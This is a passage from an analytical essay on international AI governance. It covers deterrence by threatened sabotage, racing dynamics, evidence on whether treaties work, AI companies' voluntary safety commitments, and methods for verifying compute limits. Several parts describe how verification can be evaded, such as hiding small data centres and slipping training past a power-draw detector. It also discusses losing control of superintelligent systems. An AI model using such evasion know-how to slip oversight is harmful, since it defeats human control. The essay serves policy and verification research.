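The new rule narrows most of the routes on McGuire's list, but it depends on what exporters know and how well officials investigate. The day after it took effect, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore.

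### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for mutual threats of sabotage, one of Barnett and Scher's four futures. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

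The argument starts from the fear of a rival with superintelligence, who may be able to dominate everyone else or may lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Other powerful states will therefore try to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

States would mainly watch each other's projects for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. They would threaten to respond first with covert interference, then with open cyberattacks, then with physical attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. Starting with covert interference gives the rival a chance to back down.

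Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is credible because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide, many laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Most forecasts also suggest that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to act. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their red lines, avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and gradually accept inspections. They think deterrence could lead to an enforceable agreement, because states will not open their data centres to inspection without a strong reason.

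Unlike mutual assured destruction, MAIM depends on acting first. A nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate, but a state relying on MAIM has to guess when a rival is about to become dangerous.

### Red lines and escalation

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects chiefly that the red line is unclear and hard to monitor. AI speeds up research gradually, so a developer can approach full automation in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. A model that improves at ordinary programming usually also improves at AI research. A state could threaten sabotage to demand inspections, but it might need inspections to know when to make the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises a similar concern.

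Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. That is a reasonable answer to the demand for precision, but not to the problem of detection. Everybody would notice if a power grid collapsed, whereas a laboratory could hand its research over to AI without any visible change. Detection has become harder since 2025, because AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies and the remaining steps to full automation may be small.

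The threat of sabotage must also be credible enough to deter a state from bidding for dominance. Suppose success is worth *G* to the state, failure leaves it *K* worse off than holding back would have, and sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. The bid is worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *sK*, so the threat deters it only if *s* > *G*/(*G* + *K*). If *G* is 100 and *K* is 20, sabotage must work more than 83% of the time.

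MIRI doubts that sabotage would be so reliable, because developers can restore an earlier version of a model and attackers would struggle to reach enough of the hardware. Its essay describes war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on at a slower pace. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, adds that a state that stops voluntarily loses its AI programme too. In that case *K* is close to zero, and sabotage would have to be almost certain to succeed.

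Threatening wider attacks would raise *K*. If it rose to 100, a 50% chance of success would be enough, but the threat would also be much more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even when it does not stop a project, because it makes the rival spend money on protection and discourages the riskiest methods.

The danger of escalation is serious. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a plausible route to escalation. If AI projects become well protected against cyberattack and covert sabotage, a government would have only missiles left to attack them with, and might fire on a data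 centre because it wrongly believes a dangerous model is inside.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries such risks, with or without their proposals. They are partly right, since a frightened government may attack even if it does not know about MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that a race could lead to nuclear war and cannot say whether deterrence would be more dangerous. But a government that has publicly promised to attack under vague conditions may find it harder to back down.

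Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and the United States protects, disperses and partly conceals its own. The proposals differ because Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one side complete control. A preventive attack makes little sense if he is right, but if an automated research programme could suddenly become far more capable than any other, hiding data centres as he advises would make rivals more afraid of that happening.

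MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power. This would be easier to monitor and would leave more time to correct errors. But it would also stop many harmless projects, which makes the threat harder to justify unless the states have agreed on the limit beforehand.

### Narrow talks and maximum pressure

McGuire, who led work on US–China AI policy at President Biden's National Security Council, believes pressure can eventually produce an agreement. The two countries share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up and uses safety talks to seek access to American technology. The two governments have held only one such dialogue, in 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

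McGuire would limit any talks to safety, refuse to discuss export controls, and close every loophole in those controls at the same time. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, partly because China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms will. He argues that if China were falling further behind, it would have more reason to want limits on American AI, and would keep an agreement for fear that the United States would catch it cheating.

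McGuire thinks the alternatives are to loosen the controls and hope for good faith, or to wait for a disaster that frightens Beijing into cooperating. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached no substantive nuclear agreements before the Cuban Missile Crisis, then signed two within nine months of it.

The plan explains why China might agree, but not why the United States would. A government two years ahead has little need to accept limits, and its companies would argue strongly against them. The first US–Soviet treaty to limit long-range nuclear missiles was signed in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. McGuire also thinks any agreement made today would be impossible to verify. He expects better American AI to make cheating detectable later, which is possible but unproven.

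Maximum pressure also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a great power to consider sabotage if it falls far behind in AI. If they are right, a two-year American lead might frighten China into attacking data centres instead of negotiating.

### Does seeking a lead start the race?

The most serious objection to trying to keep a lead is that doing so may cause a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, its rival becomes more convinced that it must race too and that mutual restraint is impossible. Racing also leaves less time for safety work, which increases the danger to the winner as well.

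The table shows what a country gets in a modified version of the prisoner's dilemma between countries A and B over a safety rule. Racing is worth less in this version, because a race makes disaster more likely and the winner may not gain lasting dominance. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

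In this table, racing no longer brings any gain over restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether one country's choice changes the other's. If the numbers are taken literally and China has a 20% chance of holding back when the United States races, racing is worth 1.4 to the United States. Holding back is worth more only if it raises that chance above about 47%.

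Nobody knows whether American restraint would have such a large effect. In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no evidence that China was racing to build AI that matches humans at everything, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. McGuire thinks China's main concern is falling behind. China's turn towards Huawei chips fits either view, since a country may want its own supply of chips without rushing to build superintelligence.

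Amodei answers that the race will happen by default, and that export controls slow one competitor without speeding up the other. This is a good defence of controls, but it does not justify pushing American companies to go faster. The targeted country can still see controls as part of a race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing a rival as one of a racing country's two priorities. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz takes a middle position that seems sensible. He agrees with Amodei on export controls but objects to Amodei's aggressively adversarial description of the contest.

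A lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it to slow down. An American company can't easily slow down alone, because its American competitors may be much closer behind than China is. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a law could bind all of them, and in his June essay he calls for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Until Congress passes such a law, American companies will decide for themselves how much of the country's lead to use for safety.

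## Whether treaties and voluntary commitments change behaviour

People who would prioritise treaties, national regulation, standards or unilateral measures disagree on four factual questions: whether agreements work, whether anyone can check compliance, whether the main powers would join, and how much time there is.

McBride and Thierer expect countries to cheat on agreements once their security is at stake, and MIRI's draft treaty would achieve little if the great powers cheated. Political scientists and lawyers have studied the effects of past treaties for decades. Their results for treaties outside trade are mostly discouraging, though some of the studies offer weaker evidence than their headline findings suggest.

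### The largest review of the evidence

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of research on the effects of treaties, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier and Hoffman explain in a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that the team looked for every quantitative study of a treaty between more than two countries. It searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

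One study found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but it found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. A few may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, went on to have more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

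Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. By this standard, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reporting and has no penalties, looks weaker than MIRI's draft, which provides for sanctions and harsher measures. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums also seemed to do better, and measured effects were larger at signing than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations may influence governments more than the resulting law.

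Trade treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism, probably because the members can punish each other. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that countries exchange concessions in trade deals, so one can withdraw its own if its partner cheats. By contrast, a government that breaks a treaty against torture does not deprive other governments of any comparable benefit. Retaliation in kind is awkward for AI because if China secretly broke a limit on training, the obvious American response would be to break it too, which would increase the danger to both countries. An AI treaty therefore needs some other penalty, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

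The review is a weak guide to security treaties because it excludes agreements between two countries, including most American–Soviet arms treaties. Those treaties are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties outside trade may simply lack rigorous studies.

The method of combining results makes this problem worse. The team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If one study estimates that an arms treaty cut weapons by 20%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, its z-statistic is about 1.3, too low to count as statistically significant. A trade study with far more data might estimate an effect of 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which gives a z-statistic of 4. The trade treaty then looks much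 more successful, although its estimated effect is a tenth as large. Few countries have ever been close to building nuclear weapons, so even a very effective treaty against them would be unlikely to produce a high z-statistic.

### Why good compliance may mean little

States comply with most of their treaties, even though few treaties include penalties for violations. By the 1990s an influential group of scholars had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They blamed most violations on vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected changes in circumstances, and recommended help and discussion instead of punishment.

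Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that high compliance doesn't show that a treaty changed behaviour, because states can choose treaties they will find easy to keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, rather than by how well states comply.

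By this measure, some famous arms treaties achieved little. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40% and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Both countries could comply and still do much of what they had already planned. The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention is similar, because the EU will comply through a law it already had.

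Deeper treaties need stronger penalties because they make cheating more tempting. Suppose a state gains *g* once by cheating, and then loses *h* a year for *k* years because the other members stop cooperating. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*g* < *h*(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵏ).

With *d* = 0.95, two years of punishment outweigh a gain of up to 1.85*h*, and permanent punishment outweighs a gain of up to 19*h*. In a tariff model with the same value of *d*, Downs and colleagues find that two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% tariff cut. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

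If a government expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance, its gain from breaking a limit on it, *g*, is enormous, and it may expect that nobody could punish it afterwards. If it expects to lose control of the system, as Browne does, *g* is negative and it needs little persuading to comply. So how much enforcement an AI treaty needs depends heavily on what governments believe about alignment. Downs and colleagues accept a version of this point when they acknowledge that their argument fails if few important problems involve a strong temptation to cheat.

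The best evidence against the view of Downs and colleagues that deep cooperation requires enforcement comes from the end of the Cold War. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, American and Soviet nuclear warheads fell by about 40%, although the treaty had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that the treaty's terms required deep cooperation, but doubt that it caused the cuts, because the Soviet political system was disappearing at the same time. In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as they made deeper commitments. The World Trade Organization, for example, made it much harder for a violator to block retaliation.

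### Whether treaties change states or select them

Even if members of a treaty behave better than non-members, the treaty may not be the reason. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The two groups would differ from the start, so the doctors could not tell what effect the drug had.

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for things such as imports. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, members that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between the countries and still found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

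Von Stein noticed that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. Among those that eventually accepted the IMF article, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. The IMF usually asked countries to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards. After adjusting for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets, she concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

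Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, respond that a treaty can both influence which states join and constrain those that do. Governments that expect to face consequences for breaking a promise will be careful about making one, and may begin to comply before they sign. Some of the improvement that von Stein attributes to selection could therefore be an early effect of the treaty.

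Simmons and Hopkins also dispute the statistics. Von Stein's method gives an effect of about 13 points instead of 27, but they show that correcting for selection accounts for only about 4 points of the difference. Most of the rest comes from other choices, such as how to adjust for the time since a country's last restriction. When they compared countries that had signed with similar countries that had not, they got an effect close to the original estimate.

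This reply makes a persuasive case that selection does not rule out a real effect. But the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method used to estimate it, and a promise about currency payments demands less of a government than a promise to give up a possible military advantage. For AI, selection could be useful because a government that accepts intrusive inspections reveals something about its intentions, but this does not help if the government most likely to build a dangerous system stays out.

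### Making a treaty worth keeping

The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that an environmental treaty must be self-enforcing, because no world government can enforce it. Each member has to be better off staying than leaving.

The earlier example of a safety rule shows why this is hard. Suppose that ten countries can each adopt a rule that costs the adopter 6 units and is worth 4 to every country. Two of them can form a stable treaty. Each gets 8 from the two rules and pays 6, for a gain of 2. If either leaves, the other has no reason to continue, so both lose that gain. A third country would pay 6 to gain another 4, so it stays out and still gets the 8. The treaty therefore stops at two members, although each country would gain 34 if all ten adopted the rule.

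Members can solve the problem by penalising outsiders. If they impose trade restrictions that cost each outsider more than 2, joining becomes worthwhile for the third country and every country after it. A treaty between the United States and China could last without such restrictions while only those two could build frontier AI, because each would know that leaving would end the other's restraint. Once a third country could build it, the two would need to penalise that country for staying out.

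### Four treaties

Four well-known treaties differ widely in how their members checked compliance and how much they cheated.

| Treaty | What it limited | How members checked | Known cheating | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | National reports; scientists' measurements of the air | Smuggling in the 1990s; secret production in China in the 2010s | Countries phased out nearly all of the chemicals |
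| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to new states | International inspections | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than diplomats expected in the 1960s |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections; complaints to the UN Security Council | A huge Soviet programme | States ended their open programmes, while the Soviet one grew in secret |
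| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five navies | No inspections; published figures and spying | Ships well over the weight limits | Navies scrapped ships and mostly stopped building battleships until the mid-1930s |

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that worked. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on why environmental treaties fail, treats it as an exception and credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. In 1996, Downs and colleagues doubted its effect, noting that most of the early cuts came before ratification and quoting Barrett's judgement that the protocol may have achieved little more than countries would have done alone. That judgement now looks too harsh, because governments later tightened the limits into a full phase-out that included developing countries. The protocol also changed incentives in the way Barrett's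 theory requires, because members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members and paid poorer countries to switch away from them.

AI resembles this case in that a few companies make the crucial input, advanced chips. But chemical companies could sell replacements for the banned substances, while companies and governments that want the most capable AI have no good substitute.

Only North Korea has withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. This slightly overstates the treaty's success, since North Korea broke the rules while still a member, then left and tested a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Selection again makes the treaty's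 effect hard to judge, because many members had no wish for nuclear weapons or relied on American protection. Thirteen quantitative studies have reached conflicting results on that effect, and a second CSIS article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, discusses whether statistics can measure it at all.

Frontier AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a scarce physical input. For AI this is computing power, which research cited by Scholefield and colleagues describes as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, which gave them a strong interest in enforcing it on everyone else, whereas a limit on superintelligence would have to restrain the United States and China.

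The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest warning that a treaty may not change behaviour. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official text, yet it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. The United States complied, but it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Members have never agreed on inspections, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* predicts that they would struggle to agree on any new obligation today.

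AI facilities, like biological ones, can do both permitted and forbidden work, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. But training a frontier model still takes an enormous data centre, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. A secret AI project on the scale of the Soviet programme would therefore be harder to hide, at least until better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs.

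Great powers did not always keep to the numerical limits in the Washington Naval Treaty. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan announced. They also mention the giant battleship *Yamato*, although Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to some that they knew about or suspected. This may help explain why Hoffman's team found no benefit from transparency rules alone, since finding a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it.

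The Washington Naval Treaty stopped an expensive battleship race for over a decade, but the navies then competed in cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser and not the number. An AI agreement could easily have the same problem. Developers might turn to better algorithms under a compute cap, or to reinforcement learning under a limit on perplexity. Battleships took years to build, so Japan's rivals had time to respond when it announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so parties to an AI agreement could have much less time to respond if one of them left.

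### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have made governments several promises that no court can enforce. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies, including to test models before release and protect their weights. Apple joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

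The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret gets no credit for that security. They also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and some of them would probably have tested their models without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did to fulfil them, partly so that outsiders can see what changed.

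The promises that 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit are better evidence because they had a deadline. Thresholds for intolerable risk were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, as the law firm Freshfields noted. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a safety framework before Seoul. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve frameworks, several of which had appeared in the days before the French summit. The promises very likely caused some companies to write a framework, or at least to write it sooner.

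The companies' safety frameworks often lacked substance. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 companies had not kept every part of their promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so demanding criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

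The weakest parts were often the ones that would restrain a company most. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and several judged their risks relative to those of competitors. Such vague wording makes it hard to prove that a company broke a commitment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that outside reviewers who grade the commitments as written may have to rely heavily on interpretation. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework under California's SB 53.

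The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has reviewers grade companies on their practices as well as their policies. None of the nine companies in its latest index, from July 2026, received more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last, but the European Commission could not enforce the relevant AI Act rules until August, so the result does not show that the Act has failed.

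Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

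Companies mostly kept the easy promise to publish a document and loosened the harder promise to stop, which is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was an exception that required a sacrifice, but no rival had to follow. Companies facing competition are more likely to keep a promise to stop if breaking it carries a penalty, or if their main rivals are bound by the same promise.

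## Whether compliance with a limit on AI can be checked

A limit on AI can be enforced only if violations can be detected. To check a limit on AI training, an inspector needs to know where the AI chips are, what they are computing, and what the resulting models can do. Finding the chips is easiest, because they are physical objects and very few factories can make them. Telling what a chip is computing is harder, because the same chip can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model. Judging what a model can do is harder still, because the tests are unreliable.

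*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses the main verification methods against a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could probably check many kinds of agreement, but most of the methods need years of development, and until then inspectors would need more physical access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements, also under pessimistic assumptions. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ideal as proving that each side is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets, but today's methods mostly achieve one at the expense of the other.

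| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Who owns declared chips, and where they are | Undeclared chips | Moderate | Possible within a year |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones | Low | Available now |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Small sites, and sites with their own generators | Moderate | Available where utilities cooperate |
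| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Secret sites | High | Available now, if governments agree |
| Records of chip activity | False claims about declared work | Work on chips outside the records | High | Pilots |
| Secure hardware | A chip's location or activity, from a distance | Chips without it, or chips that someone has tampered with | Low once installed | Probably two years or more |
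| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and intentions | Small, loyal teams | High for the people involved | Available now |

### Finding the chips

Under a registration scheme, owners tell a regulator which AI chips they have and where, and update the register when they sell or move any. New chips are fairly easy to register, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Chips already in use are harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI matched only 15% to a particular site, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work.

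Plan A's estimate of 98.5% would leave only about 300,000. That estimate is optimistic but not absurd, because governments can force sellers to disclose their records and can use spies, and Epoch AI could do neither.

Inspectors can check the register by visiting data centres and looking for a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Cameras can show whether the operator moves any chips between visits. But inspectors also learn a good deal about a company's or an army's equipment, and their visits don't cover undeclared sites.

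Satellites can find some undeclared data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has rows of cooling towers, which are unusual for such a small building. One equal to 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one equal to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

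How much this matters depends on the cap. The table uses the same assumption as the earlier calculation for MIRI's draft, that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| H100s at one site | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Doubtful | 12 days | 3 years |
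| 100 | No | 4 months | 32 years |

Satellites could help enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but would do little to enforce one of 10²⁴. A government might evade even the higher cap by linking many small sites, which newer training methods make easier. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

A chip could also help prove its location. Trusted servers would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device pose as the chip. H100s already have such a key, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would survive an attack by a major government. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop.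 A tamper-proof case for existing chips, with a small trusted processor inside, might take one to two years to develop, plus another year to produce and fit.

### What the chips are computing

A data centre could show that it has obeyed a cap by accounting for nearly all of its chips' time. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would check that too few hours remained unexplained for a forbidden training run. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the records might have to be very complete, because a run of that size takes about 280,000 H100-hours, only 4% of what 10,000 H100s provide in a month. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same data centre would need nearly four months of all its chips' time to break the rule.

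Inspectors can test the records by repeating some of the work. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model and notes which data it will use next. Inspectors pick some of these copies, rerun the next stretch of training and compare the results. They need a data centre that both governments trust with the code and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Differences in rounding can also change the results slightly, even when the records are accurate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses this problem for inference (running a finished model).

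*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would make it harder for an operator to falsify its records later. The proposal does not settle whether the declared work was allowed.

Engineers have begun to build systems for checking compliance. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a pilot that monitors network traffic and reruns declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures.

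Inspectors might also recognise forbidden work from the electricity a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23 hours of activity. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of AI training, and in one test they caught only 43% of training disguised in a way they had not seen before. Kimpson's detector learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training Kimpson had hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

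This is an impressive result for one chip running a small model, but an operator trying to cheat would study the detector and adapt. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. Kimpson also found that an operator could completely hide one kind of disguised run, without the inspector noticing, by slipping 90 seconds of training into the 28-minute recording that set the alarm threshold.

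Another approach is to make large training runs physically difficult. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot sends out only text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because it needs no access to code and only minor changes to existing equipment. But 128 H100s could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so the method suits a high cap better than a low one. It may also be less effective against reinforcement learning, which largely involves generating practice answers and so resembles ordinary use.

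Secure hardware could eventually replace much of this access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a tamper-proof unit beside each chip that would count operations, record which data the chip used and erase its secrets if anyone opened the unit. There is no prototype of a more ambitious scheme, in which several parties would have to approve a training run before the chips could start it.

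Progress has been slow partly because little effort has gone into it. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo and would benefit from more funding, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on verification, and that total spending has been below £15 million. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools. American and Chinese researchers have started to compare options together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research and testing.

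### What the models can do

An agreement that limits capability instead of compute requires governments to test each other's models. A developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, and either side could steal secrets during the test. Some Nvidia chips have a secure mode that could help with both problems by running only code both sides have approved and hiding the data from both. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon, but again doubt that existing chips could resist a major government.

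A poor test remains uninformative even with secure chips. Scholefield and colleagues point out that a model may answer difficult biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. They cite Righetti's proposal to start from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could do the work with a model's help. Such a trial would be much more persuasive than a set of biology questions, but it would take much longer.

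Even a good test covers only the copies of a model that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose keeping a model's weights inside closely guarded data centres, which is impossible once a developer has published them.

### How fast a compute cap erodes

If better algorithms and data make training *a* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap *C* on training compute allows a model as capable as one that would take *C* × *a*ᵗ to train today. The earlier calculation for Finke's plan used *a* = 3, which makes this amount 27 times the cap after three years.

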